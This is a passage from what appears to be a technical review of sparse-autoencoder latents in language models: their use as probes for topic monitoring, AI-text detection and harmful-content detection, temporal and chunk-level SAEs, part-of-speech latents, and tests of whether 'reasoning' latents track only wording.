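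Goodfire was surprised that latents performed best and offers four possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real text may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE had eight times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, while most SAEs in earlier studies had 32 times as many, so it may have split concepts less. The task was to label single tokens rather than whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama-3.1 does not officially support.

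The last reason has some direct support. On synthetic data, latents beat raw activations in Japanese and in the two languages combined, but not in English alone. Goodfire used different SAEs for these comparisons, and a different version of Llama for Japanese, so language may not fully explain the difference. In a separate experiment with wrong labels, latents generally beat raw activations in English too. The argument about width is weaker, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference to probes on their datasets.

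Decision trees may also suit latents better than raw activations. Each split in a tree compares one input with a cutoff, which works well if one latent fires on postcodes, but less well on single dimensions of a raw activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which can combine all the dimensions at once, and still found XGBoost better on raw activations, so the way trees split can explain only part of the difference.

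### Selection rules for topic monitoring

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, also labelled single tokens, and they gave the same detectors either latents or raw activations as input. Their system tracks the topic of a model's response as the model writes it, so that a billing assistant, for example, can be stopped when it drifts into legal advice. They used 10,000 synthetic conversations covering seven business topics, and most of the conversations changed topic at least once.

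Mallagundla and Patel built detectors on the last ten of the layers they used from Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B. Each layer's SAE had 16,384 latents, and they kept the detectors small by selecting 150 latents per layer with one of four rules.

**Summation** adds up each latent's activation over all training tokens and keeps the latents with the largest totals. It uses no labels, so it favours latents that fire often or strongly, whatever they represent.

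**The F-statistic** compares how much a latent's average differs between topics with how much its values vary within a topic. For C topics and N tokens, it is

F = [Σ_c n_c (m_c − m)² / (C − 1)] / [Σ_c Σ_t (f_t − m_c)² / (N − C)]

Here n_c is the number of tokens on topic c, m_c is the latent's average on those tokens, m is its overall average, and the sum over t covers the values f_t on topic c. The table applies the formula to latents A and B from the mean-difference example. A has values 2, 2, 2, 0 on one topic and zeros on the other, while B has 12, 9, 2, 1 on one and 8, 5, 3, 0 on the other.

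| Latent | Total activation | Difference between averages | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 / 0.5 = 9 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 8 / 20 = 0.4 |

Summation and the mean-difference rule both rank B above A, but the F-statistic ranks A higher. With two classes, the F-statistic gives the same ranking as Cohen's d, but it can be used with any number of classes.

**Group lasso** trains a linear classifier on all the latents at once. Each latent has seven weights, one per topic, and the penalty treats them as a group:

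penalty = λ Σᵢ √(wᵢ₁² + wᵢ₂² + … + wᵢ₇²)

The group lasso penalty pushes a latent's seven weights toward zero just as strongly when they are small. If the latent doesn't reduce the classifier's error enough to offset the penalty, all seven weights become zero and the latent drops out. Mallagundla and Patel used a version that also penalises individual weights. Group lasso fits the latents together, so a duplicate adds little, whereas the F-statistic scores each latent separately and can select two that carry the same information.

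**Per-token selection** keeps the 150 strongest latents on each token, so the selected set changes from token to token. It uses no labels, but the detector needs an input for every latent that might be selected, about 54,000.

Mallagundla and Patel tested each rule with three small networks, which differ in how they use earlier tokens. The GRU keeps a running summary, the ConvNeXt reads a window of recent tokens, and the transformer can use every earlier token. The table gives the results on Gemma-3-4B, with F1 averaged over the seven topics.

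| Input | GRU | ConvNeXt | Transformer | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Group lasso | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 | 1.4–3.6 million |
| Per-token selection | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 14.9–42.5 million |
| Raw activations, no SAE | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 7.6–20.7 million |

The two rules that use labels gave almost the same results, and the F-statistic takes less compute because it needs only one pass through the data. Summation did clearly worse on this model, but its results were much closer to the others on the smaller Gemma.

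Summation's weakness was more serious on text that Gemma wrote itself. Such text has no token labels, so Mallagundla and Patel measured the share of tokens that the detector assigned to a topic the user had asked about. For the GRU on Gemma-3-4B, this share was 69% with summation and 95% with the F-statistic. The summation detector also depended heavily on one layer. Setting that layer's latents to zero reduced the overlap between predicted and true topics by 32.5 points, while the F-statistic detector lost at most 1.2 points from any one layer.

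The SAE made the detector smaller but not more accurate, since raw activations matched or beat the best fixed selection of latents almost everywhere. The saving shrinks if we count the encoder weights needed to compute the selected latents, about 3.8 million on Gemma-3-4B. The totals are then about 5.2–7.4 million parameters with the SAE and 7.6–20.7 million without it. Mallagundla and Patel did not try compressing the raw activations by another method, such as PCA, which might have saved as much.

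### Detecting text written by AI

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) selected latents that people could understand. They wanted a detector whose decisions could be explained, because schools and journals use such tools to judge individuals.

Their selection rule works as follows:

1. A language model describes each latent and then uses the description to predict how active the latent is on 50 documents, much as in the interpretability test of Korznikov and colleagues.
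2. The latent's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels. Latents with scores below 0.7 drop out.
3. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty learns which of the remaining latents indicate AI text, using each latent's highest value in the document.

Only the last step, the regression, uses labels. The filter keeps a latent if its description accurately predicts when it fires, so a latent for the word "thorough" passes whether or not the word helps predict authorship. The regression then determines whether the latent is relevant.

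Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-2-2B to detect AI text and compared latents from four layers of the original and fine-tuned models. The training data contained human writing and text from 41 language models. The table gives AUCs for the filtered latents and for the fine-tuned model.

| Detector | Same distribution | Shifted test | RAID, another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no SAE | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
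| Latents from the fine-tuned model | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Latents from the original model, original SAE | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Latents from the original model, SAE fine-tuned on this text | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The SAEs that did better under the shift had worse reconstructions. The SAEs that Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned on the original model's activations left 11–15% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Those for the fine-tuned model left only 3–5% unexplained, with far fewer active latents.

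However, these SAEs reconstructed the activations of different models. Fine-tuning probably made the activations simpler and easier to reconstruct, but also more specific to the training data. The fine-tuned model had trouble with the shifted text even without an SAE, and this weakness carried over to its latents. The result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good detection, but it doesn't show that worse reconstruction helps.

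The result also doesn't show that the original model's latents are better than its raw activations, because Dugan and colleagues did not train a dense probe on those activations. The advantage may come simply from leaving the model unchanged. The filter lowered the original SAE's AUC on the shifted test from 0.942 to 0.882, but made almost no difference for the SAE fine-tuned on this text.

Many of the most useful latents tracked surface properties. In a separate dataset of academic peer reviews, one latent fired on double colons after bold headings. It was active in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. A latent for "I" at the start of a sentence indicated a human author. In the broader collection, the original SAE's top latents included ones for web page code and software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it.

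Using a latent like the one for question marks is plainly a mistake when the target is harmful intent. It is less clearly a mistake when the target is AI-generated text, because style may be part of that target. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is legitimate evidence if a model shows it in many contexts, and that the operator should decide case by case. The operator can use the latents' descriptions to decide, but relying on them is not always safe. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions matched their latents almost perfectly, and the others tended to be too broad.

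### What separates the successes from the failure

One difference between the studies is how much latents could have improved on the dense probe. The dense probe scored 0.999 in the DeepMind study, so latents could at best have tied it. On Fomin's unseen datasets, the dense probe scored only 0.912 on Llama, but latents still did worse.

The number of latents may also matter. DeepMind's sparse probes used at most 50, while Rakuten's classifier could use all 32,768. More latents don't guarantee success, though, since the probe on DeepMind's reconstructions and Fomin's classifier on Llama could also use every latent.

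Some of the better results come from how a monitor combines tokens. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI, using an SAE with about 512,000 latents. Their targets included harassment and violence, which experts labeled. They max-pooled the latents across tokens and kept the 1,000 with the largest mean difference between positive and negative examples. On data similar to the training data, this worked better than a probe that read only the last token's raw activations.

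The advantage seems to come from collecting evidence spread over many tokens. Max-pooling the raw activations did not help. For movie reviews, where the last token already sums up the sentiment, latents read at that token did better than pooled ones. Pooling helped only slightly in the DeepMind study, and Smith and colleagues think this is because the model gathers the evidence of harm at the marker that ends the user's turn. Tillman and Mossing did not compare their latents with an attention-pooled probe, which might have collected the same evidence from raw activations.

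Tillman and Mossing's pooled latents were less reliable under distribution shift. In two of four comparisons, they transferred worse than the last-token probe that had similar accuracy on familiar data, mainly when the training data was in English and the test data was in other languages. Adding a question about the target to the end of the text, then probing the last token, transferred at least as well as the ordinary probe in all four. This method needs no SAE, but it takes extra computation for each message.

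The kind of target can't be the whole explanation. It may matter that phone numbers and addresses are much more concrete than harmful intent, but topics are fairly concrete too, and there latents only matched raw activations. Fomin's results also differ between models on the same datasets and labels. On Gemma-3-27B, probes on latents classified 76.2% of prompts from unseen datasets correctly, compared with 68.3% for probes on raw activations, while on Llama raw activations did better. This comparison uses accuracy rather than AUC, so a badly placed cutoff may account for part of the difference. If the reversal is real, it must come from the model, the SAE or the layer, and an operator can't tell from the target alone which kind of probe will work better.

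## Subject matter versus grammar

Several of the latents described so far predicted a label by responding to punctuation or formatting. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that this is typical of ordinary SAEs, which they say encode mostly words and grammar and little of what a text is about. One way to test this is to label each token with its subject, source passage and part of speech, and see how well a probe predicts each label from the latents. For a token in an exam question on genetics, the subject is genetics, the source passage is that question, and the part of speech might be noun.

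### Reconstructing one token at a time

In one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues found dozens of latents that fire on the word "the". This could mean that language models represent little beyond such surface patterns, or that SAE training misses the rest. The researchers favour the second explanation because training treats every token as an independent example, even though a text's subject usually stays the same over many tokens while its grammar changes from one token to the next.

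A made-up example shows how this could happen. In a passage of 100 tokens, every activation contains a topic direction at size 2 and a direction for the token's own word at size 5, and all these directions are at right angles to each other. On each token, omitting the topic adds 4 to the squared error and omitting the word adds 25, so an SAE that can activate only one more latent reconstructs the activation better by encoding the word. In the average of the 100 activations, the topic direction still has size 2, but the direction of a word that occurs once has size 0.05. Omitting the topic now adds 4 to the squared error and omitting the word adds 0.0025, so encoding the topic reduces the error more.

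### Temporal SAEs

A Temporal SAE reconstructs the activation of one token at a time, but its training also compares neighbouring tokens. The first 20% of its latents form a high-level group and the rest form a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and all the latents must reconstruct it together.

A contrastive loss pushes the high-level latents to stay similar from one token to the next. For token i in a training batch, it is

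−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the high-level latents on token i and those on the token just before token j. The loss is low if token i resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors of other tokens in the batch, which mostly come from other texts. A second term does the same in the opposite direction.

With two tokens in the batch, a similarity of 0.9 to the right predecessor and 0.1 to the wrong one gives a loss of 0.37. If the high-level latents had the same values on every token, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69, so the SAE can't lower this loss by making those latents constant.

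Bhalla and colleagues compared Temporal, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, all with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20. Using questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they trained probes to predict the exam category (such as "Professional Medicine"), the question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes used 1 to 20 latents, chosen by mean difference, and others used all of them. Probes on the Temporal SAEs predicted category and question clearly better than probes on the other two, and part of speech about as well. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and other web text.

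Changing how the Temporal SAE is trained raises probe scores on some labels but lowers them on others. The table shows how the scores of five-latent probes on Pythia change relative to the standard Temporal SAE.

| Variation | Category | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
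| Penalise change between neighbours, without contrasting other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The gains on question labels are the least surprising, because the contrastive loss directly trains the latents to differ between passages. The gains on exam category are better evidence about subject matter, because the training does not group different questions by field.

The two groups overlap in what they encode. When Bhalla and colleagues probed each group separately, the high-level latents predicted category and question better, but both groups predicted part of speech equally well. High-level latents could also track surface properties such as length. In a collection of chatbot replies that people had compared in pairs, latents for "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language" were more active on the rejected replies. This was mainly because the rejected replies were longer,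 averaging 49 tokens against 38 for the preferred ones.

The extra loss had little effect on reconstruction. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than BatchTopK. Absorption was also about the same as in the Matryoshka SAE.

### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, object that a Temporal SAE must still reproduce every token's activation, so its training still favours surface detail. Their chunk-level SAEs encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers take two neighbouring chunks, A and B, from one document and run the language model on each separately, so that neither chunk's activations contain information copied from the other. If μ is a chunk's average activation and x̂(μ) is the SAE's output for it, the main terms of the loss are

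Mean-Chunk: ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_A)‖²

Cross-Chunk: ½ ‖μ_B − x̂(μ_A)‖² + ½ ‖μ_A − x̂(μ_B)‖²

Mean-Chunk reconstructs its own input, Cross-Chunk predicts the next chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both. Averaging over a chunk weakens the signal from a word that occurs once, but not from formatting found throughout, so Mean-Chunk can still encode formatting. Training rewards Cross-Chunk only for encoding what helps predict the next chunk, but that can include style and formatting, which often carry over from one chunk to the next.

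Wang and colleagues trained a Mean-Chunk SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same billion tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B. Each had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at once. To see what typical latents respond to, they drew 1,000 at random from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent passed if one concept explained at least six of the texts and no rule about wording or format was enough to explain the pattern. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for Temporal.

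The comparison with Temporal is limited because the sample came from all of a Temporal SAE's latents, while the contrastive loss applies only to the high-level fifth. If every high-level latent had passed and every low-level one had failed, the score would have been only about 20%. The result supports the claim that most latents in a Temporal SAE follow surface detail, but it provides little evidence about the high-level latents, which are supposed to carry the subject.

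Mean-Chunk's advantage also did not extend to every test of subject matter. Wang and colleagues encoded scientific papers from eight fields and checked whether each paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field. They did 66.6% of the time for Mean-Chunk, 66.7% for BatchTopK, 67.8% for Temporal and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk. Averaging made individual latents easier to describe by concept, but only predicting the neighbouring chunk brought papers on the same subject clearly closer together. The token-level SAEs still did better than Cross-Chunk on economics and mathematics.

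Cross-Chunk had its largest reported lead in retrieval. The task was to match a chunk with another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. Some advantage is unsurprising because the task is close to Cross-Chunk's training objective, which rewards whatever two chunks of a document have in common.

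Another test used passages containing backtracking, in which someone revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. Wang and colleagues chose one latent per SAE to detect backtracking and set its cutoff so that it flagged at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then had a language model rewrite 100 passages to keep the backtracking but remove cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the rewritten passages. The latents from BatchTopK and Temporal detected under 5%, no more than the false alarm rate the cutoff allowed.

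This is good evidence that the two token-level latents depended on particular words, but the test was biased against them because the rewriting also removed words that had activated them in the original passages. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, Temporal had the highest detection rate.

Wang and colleagues also wrote passages that kept the cue words but contained no such reasoning. They scored each latent by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detected and the share of these cue-only passages it correctly ignored, so a latent that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59–64%, which is only modestly better than never firing.

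### Part-of-speech latents

If ordinary SAEs favour grammar, they might be expected to have clean latents for nouns or verbs. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for them in a token-level SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B. They used English texts in which linguists' labels assign each word to one of 17 parts of speech, and selected latents as follows:

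1. For each part of speech, train an L1-penalised classifier and rank the latents by their positive weights.
2. Going down the ranking, keep latents until at least 95% of the words in that category activate one or more of them.
3. Combine the 17 groups.

This left 498 latents. A classifier that used only these was 87% accurate, compared with 88% for one that used all the latents. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 with random latents, and to 24% when they replaced all of them. Part of speech is therefore easy to recover from a small share of the SAE's latents, though a dense probe on the same layer was more accurate, at 92%.

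A probe could get such results by memorising which words are nouns and which are verbs. As a control, Bondielli and colleagues gave every distinct word a random part of speech and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 54%, so memorising arbitrary labels can't account for the full 88%. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

The SAE result doesn't show that the latents represent a word's grammatical role in its sentence, because one of the paper's own baselines, a probe on the model's input embeddings, was also 88% accurate. An input embedding depends only on the token, not on the words around it. Words with the same part of speech can have similar embeddings, which helps a probe predict real labels but not random ones.

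The groups also fired on many words outside their categories. On new text, most groups fired on at least 95% of the words they were meant to cover, but a typical word activated latents from about three or four of the 17 groups. Adjective latents often fired on nouns, and verb latents often fired on nouns spelled the same as verbs, such as "drink". In short test sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups had an average recall of 0.94 but an average precision of only 0.19. Some false positives came from latents that fired on whatever word came first in a sentence.

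Categories with more varied words mostly needed larger groups of latents. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed about four latents, and adjectives about 81. Bondielli and colleagues point out that a few latents for specific words can cover a small category without any of them representing the category itself. These results suggest that ordinary SAEs readily encode word forms and positions but that their latents match grammatical categories only loosely, which is a narrower claim than the original complaint.

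### SAEs as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that latents represent themes. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes found across a collection. In their version, a document is represented by an embedding D, a single vector for the whole text. Each theme k has a direction, and D is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by a strength aₖ of zero or more, plus random noise:

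D = Wa + noise

The columns of W are the theme directions. To infer the themes of a document, one looks for the strengths that are most probable given D. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, which has two parts. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the first part is the squared error divided by 2σ². If large total strengths are exponentially less likely, at a rate β, and all mixtures with the same total are equally likely, the second part is β times the total strength. The sum to minimise is

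‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β Σₖ aₖ

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. The derivation also assumes that themes contribute independently. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs, with a fixed number of active themes in place of the penalty.

These steps don't require the columns of W to be themes. If D were the activation of one token, the mathematics would be the same, but the columns could equally stand for word forms or parts of speech. Interpreting them as themes depends on the choice of D, which in the experiments was always an embedding of a whole text or image. This largely removes the conflict with Bhalla and colleagues, who studied token activations. A text embedding is closer to the averages used in chunk-level SAEs, where information shared by many tokens outweighs the details of any one.

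Girrbach and Akata turned latents into topics by learning which words go with each latent and then merging similar latents. They tested the topics on five text collections by giving a language model five words from one topic and an intruder from another, and having it pick the intruder. With 50 topics, the language model found the intruder 54% of the time for the SAE and 45% of the time for the best of eight other topic models. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

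This shows that the topics are coherent, but not that the latents encode only themes. Girrbach and Akata removed common function words such as "the" before describing the latents, so they could not have identified a latent for grammar. They also acknowledge that text embeddings carry sentiment, length and style. When a topic was active on a document, a language model judged it relevant only 38% of the time on average, though this was still higher than the best rival's 29%.

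### Sets of active latents

A category that no single latent matches might still correspond to a set of latents that are active together. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with everyday categories such as birds. Earlier work by Shani and colleagues had found that the cosine similarity between a model's activations groups words roughly as people do, but hardly reflects which members people find typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the overlap between sets of active latents:

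overlap = latents active on both words / latents active on either word

The researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded the latents active on the word itself. If four latents are active on "robin", three on "penguin", and two on both, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. Clusters based on overlap matched human categories no better than clusters based on the dense activations, and in many settings the best SAE score was lower. Within most categories, overlap with the category name had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, and results for larger models were similar.

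Part of the deficit may come from the measure. Overlap ignores how strongly a latent fires and counts every latent equally, so latents for a noun after "a" would make all these words look alike. Still, sets of latents carry some meaning. Grouping 30,000 short texts by a similar measure produced sensible groups, including one about political conferences. On synthetic activations that combined two known features, sufficiently wide SAEs activated nearly the same latents as they did for the two features separately.

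Real phrases did not combine this neatly. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns. Typically, 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone stopped firing on it when adjectives were added, and the share grew with each adjective. These latents should have stayed active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

Absorption could cause this if a latent for a more specific phrase replaced a general one, but losses were similar in SAEs with Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable because each new active latent displaces another. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, the pre-activations of most of these latents had fallen to around zero, and few were strongly negative. The change from active to inactive can therefore exaggerate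 how much the underlying activation has changed, but it still matters for selection, because a set of latents chosen on bare nouns may be much less complete when those nouns appear in longer descriptions.

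## Reasoning text

Reasoning is another target that comes with distinctive wording. Language models trained to solve hard problems write long passages of working, called reasoning traces, before they answer. The traces contain plans, checks and changes of mind, but also many words such as "wait", "but" and "let". A latent that fires on traces and not on ordinary text could be responding to the reasoning or to these words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to find out which.

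### Claims of reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, made one of the most detailed claims. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write reasoning traces, with an SAE of 65,536 latents on layer 19. They compared traces with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the traces and signalled hesitation, reflection or exploration. Their selection rule, ReasonScore, favours latents that are active near these words:

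ReasonScoreᵢ = rᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − oᵢ

Here rᵢ is latent i's share of all latent activity from two tokens before to three tokens after each of the ten words, and oᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is 1 if the latent is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one, so the rule penalises latents that respond to only one word.

Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nine latents raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The best result in further tests was on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where one latent raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more of the 30 problems.

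They also looked for the 46 latents in SAEs trained on the original Llama model. None had a counterpart when the SAE was trained on ordinary text, and only 4% did when the text included reasoning traces. When the SAE was trained on the reasoning model with the traces included, 51–60% did. The words in the traces were therefore not enough to produce these latents without a change in the model. But the fine-tuning that changed the model also taught it to write words like "wait", so it could have created a direction that only promotes such words.

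In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of latent values from a run with written-out reasoning into a run without it, which made the answer more probable. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) steers with SAE latents, and *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats each decoder direction as a possible "reasoning vector". *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) explicitly starts from wording. It keeps the latents that most raise the scores of keywords for a reasoning strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model.

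### Selecting latents with Cohen's d

Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by comparing reasoning text with ordinary text, as several of the earlier studies had done. They took each latent's highest value in each text and computed Cohen's d:

dᵢ = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s

When the two groups are the same size, s is the square root of the average of their variances. In the example used for the mean-difference rule, latent A has d = 1.5/0.71 = 2.1, B has 2/4.5 = 0.45 and C has −2.1. Cohen's d therefore ranks A first, although the mean-difference rule ranked it last. C ranks last because its d is negative, and Ma and colleagues wanted only latents that are more active on reasoning.

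The reasoning text came from two collections with written-out reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions from many fields. The ordinary text came mostly from the web. Ma and colleagues cut all the text into 64-token excerpts and used 1,000 from each collection. They ran 22 configurations, which varied the model, layer, collection and selection rule, and normally kept the top 100 latents in each.

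In the main configurations, these latents had a mean d between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference. They were still weak detectors. When Ma and colleagues selected latents by AUC instead, on one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the top 100 had a mean AUC of only 0.67, which means an ordinary excerpt would outscore a reasoning excerpt about a third of the time.

### Why sparsity could favour a cue

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect latents for wording. In their model, the activation on reasoning text is

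h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which is always present at size a. The vector g stands for the content of the reasoning, which varies between traces and is spread evenly over m other directions. All the directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The amount of content in each direction is random, with mean zero and variance b²/m, so the total energy (squared length) of g averages b² for any m.

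Suppose the SAE already has a latent for every direction and finds the values that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty with weight λ. As in the earlier calculation of shrinkage, the penalty takes λ/2 off every size, and it sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue loses λ/2 only once. The content has a typical size of just b/√m in each direction, so with enough directions most of it falls below the cutoff. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy of the content latents is at most

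b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2 and the cue keeps a size of 0.8. The table shows the effect on the content.

| Directions sharing the content | Typical size in each | u | Upper bound on energy kept | Expected energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | 1% |

The last column, computed with an exact formula from the proof, shows that the bound is loose and the actual suppression is stronger.

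Similarly, if a TopK SAE has K latents available for the content, they capture at most a fraction (K/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2) of its energy. With K = 10 latents and m = 1,000 directions, this limit is about 17%.

The content disappears here only because it is spread thinly. This differs from absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over part of a more general one, because neither feature here is a special case of the other.

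The model doesn't account for the fact that real feature directions overlap, that an SAE has to learn its directions, or that its encoder only approximates the best code. The suppression also depends on the penalty being large relative to the content. If b were 5 instead of 1, about half of the energy would remain even with 100 directions.

The most important assumption is that the cue has one direction and the reasoning has many. The proof would also work if v₁ stood for "revising a plan" and g for the many ways of wording a revision. The proof therefore shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable and concentrated, but not that this must be wording. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which have to settle whether sparsity favours wording in practice.

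### Three criteria

Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all three of these criteria:

- **Specificity:** it is reliably active on reasoning text and much less active on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Invariance:** it stays active when the same reasoning is put in different words or a different style.

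They measured specificity with Cohen's d, inserted words into ordinary text to test for spurious correlation, and then had a language model write counterexamples, including paraphrases to test invariance.

### Inserting a few words

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences in the reasoning text that activated it most. They inserted a few of these into ordinary excerpts in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words. They then computed Cohen's d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered excerpts and classified the latent by the largest of the eight effects. If none of the eight had an effect, they counted the latent as context-dependent. The table shows five configurations that used the mathematics problems.

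| Model and layer | Large effect (d of 0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | None (below 0.2 or not significant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Across the 14 main configurations, the insertions activated 45–90% of the latents. With 500 excerpts per group, chance would rarely produce even a small effect, so this is good evidence that these latents respond to words. But those figures include small effects, and the insertions had a large effect on 23–66% of the latents. In the two Gemma 2 models, which Ma and colleagues cover in an appendix, they had a large effect on only 1–8%.

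In some configurations, the inserted words had more effect than real reasoning. On layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, the average effect of the best insertion was 1.47, while the difference between reasoning and ordinary text was 0.89. On layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

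In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated the test on the same layer of the DeepSeek model. They also found that inserted words strongly activated some latents but not others. When a latent responds, the test shows only that a few words are enough to raise its activation. The latent may also respond to something about the reasoning, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such mixed latents.

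### Counterexamples written by a language model

Latents that did not respond to inserted words might still respond to longer patterns. From each main configuration, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent latents, 248 in total, and tested them as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, reads the latent's top tokens and the reasoning excerpts that activate it most, and proposes what pattern it detects.
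2. Gemini writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the excerpts that keep the reasoning but change the wording.
3. Ma and colleagues run the texts through the original model. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the latent exceeds half of its highest value on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the latent stays below a tenth of that cutoff.
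4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, or until there are at least three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then judges the latent using all the evidence.

If a latent's highest value on reasoning text is 40, a false positive must exceed 20 and a false negative must stay below 2.

None of the 248 latents passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 126 latents from the additional models and selection rules also failed.

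Many of these latents respond to particular words and phrases, as the examples show. One latent on Gemma-3-4B fired on a passage about how many stickers Jane has left, which contained phrases such as "I need to examine the provided numbers". It also fired on a description of someone stocking a break room that used the words "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". It did not fire on a paraphrase of the sticker passage that said the problem required basic arithmetic and described the subtraction. Another latent fired on directions to temple ruins because they told tourists what they "first need to" do and what to do "then".

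### How strict the test was

With up to 50 attempts of each kind, Gemini could find three failures even for a latent that was right 94% of the time. Most latents did much worse. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 115 needed at most two, so at least three of at most ten texts of each kind had made the latent fail. The false negatives were also severe, since the latent had to fall below 5% of its highest value. Three latents lasted all ten rounds, but Gemini did not classify any of them as genuine.

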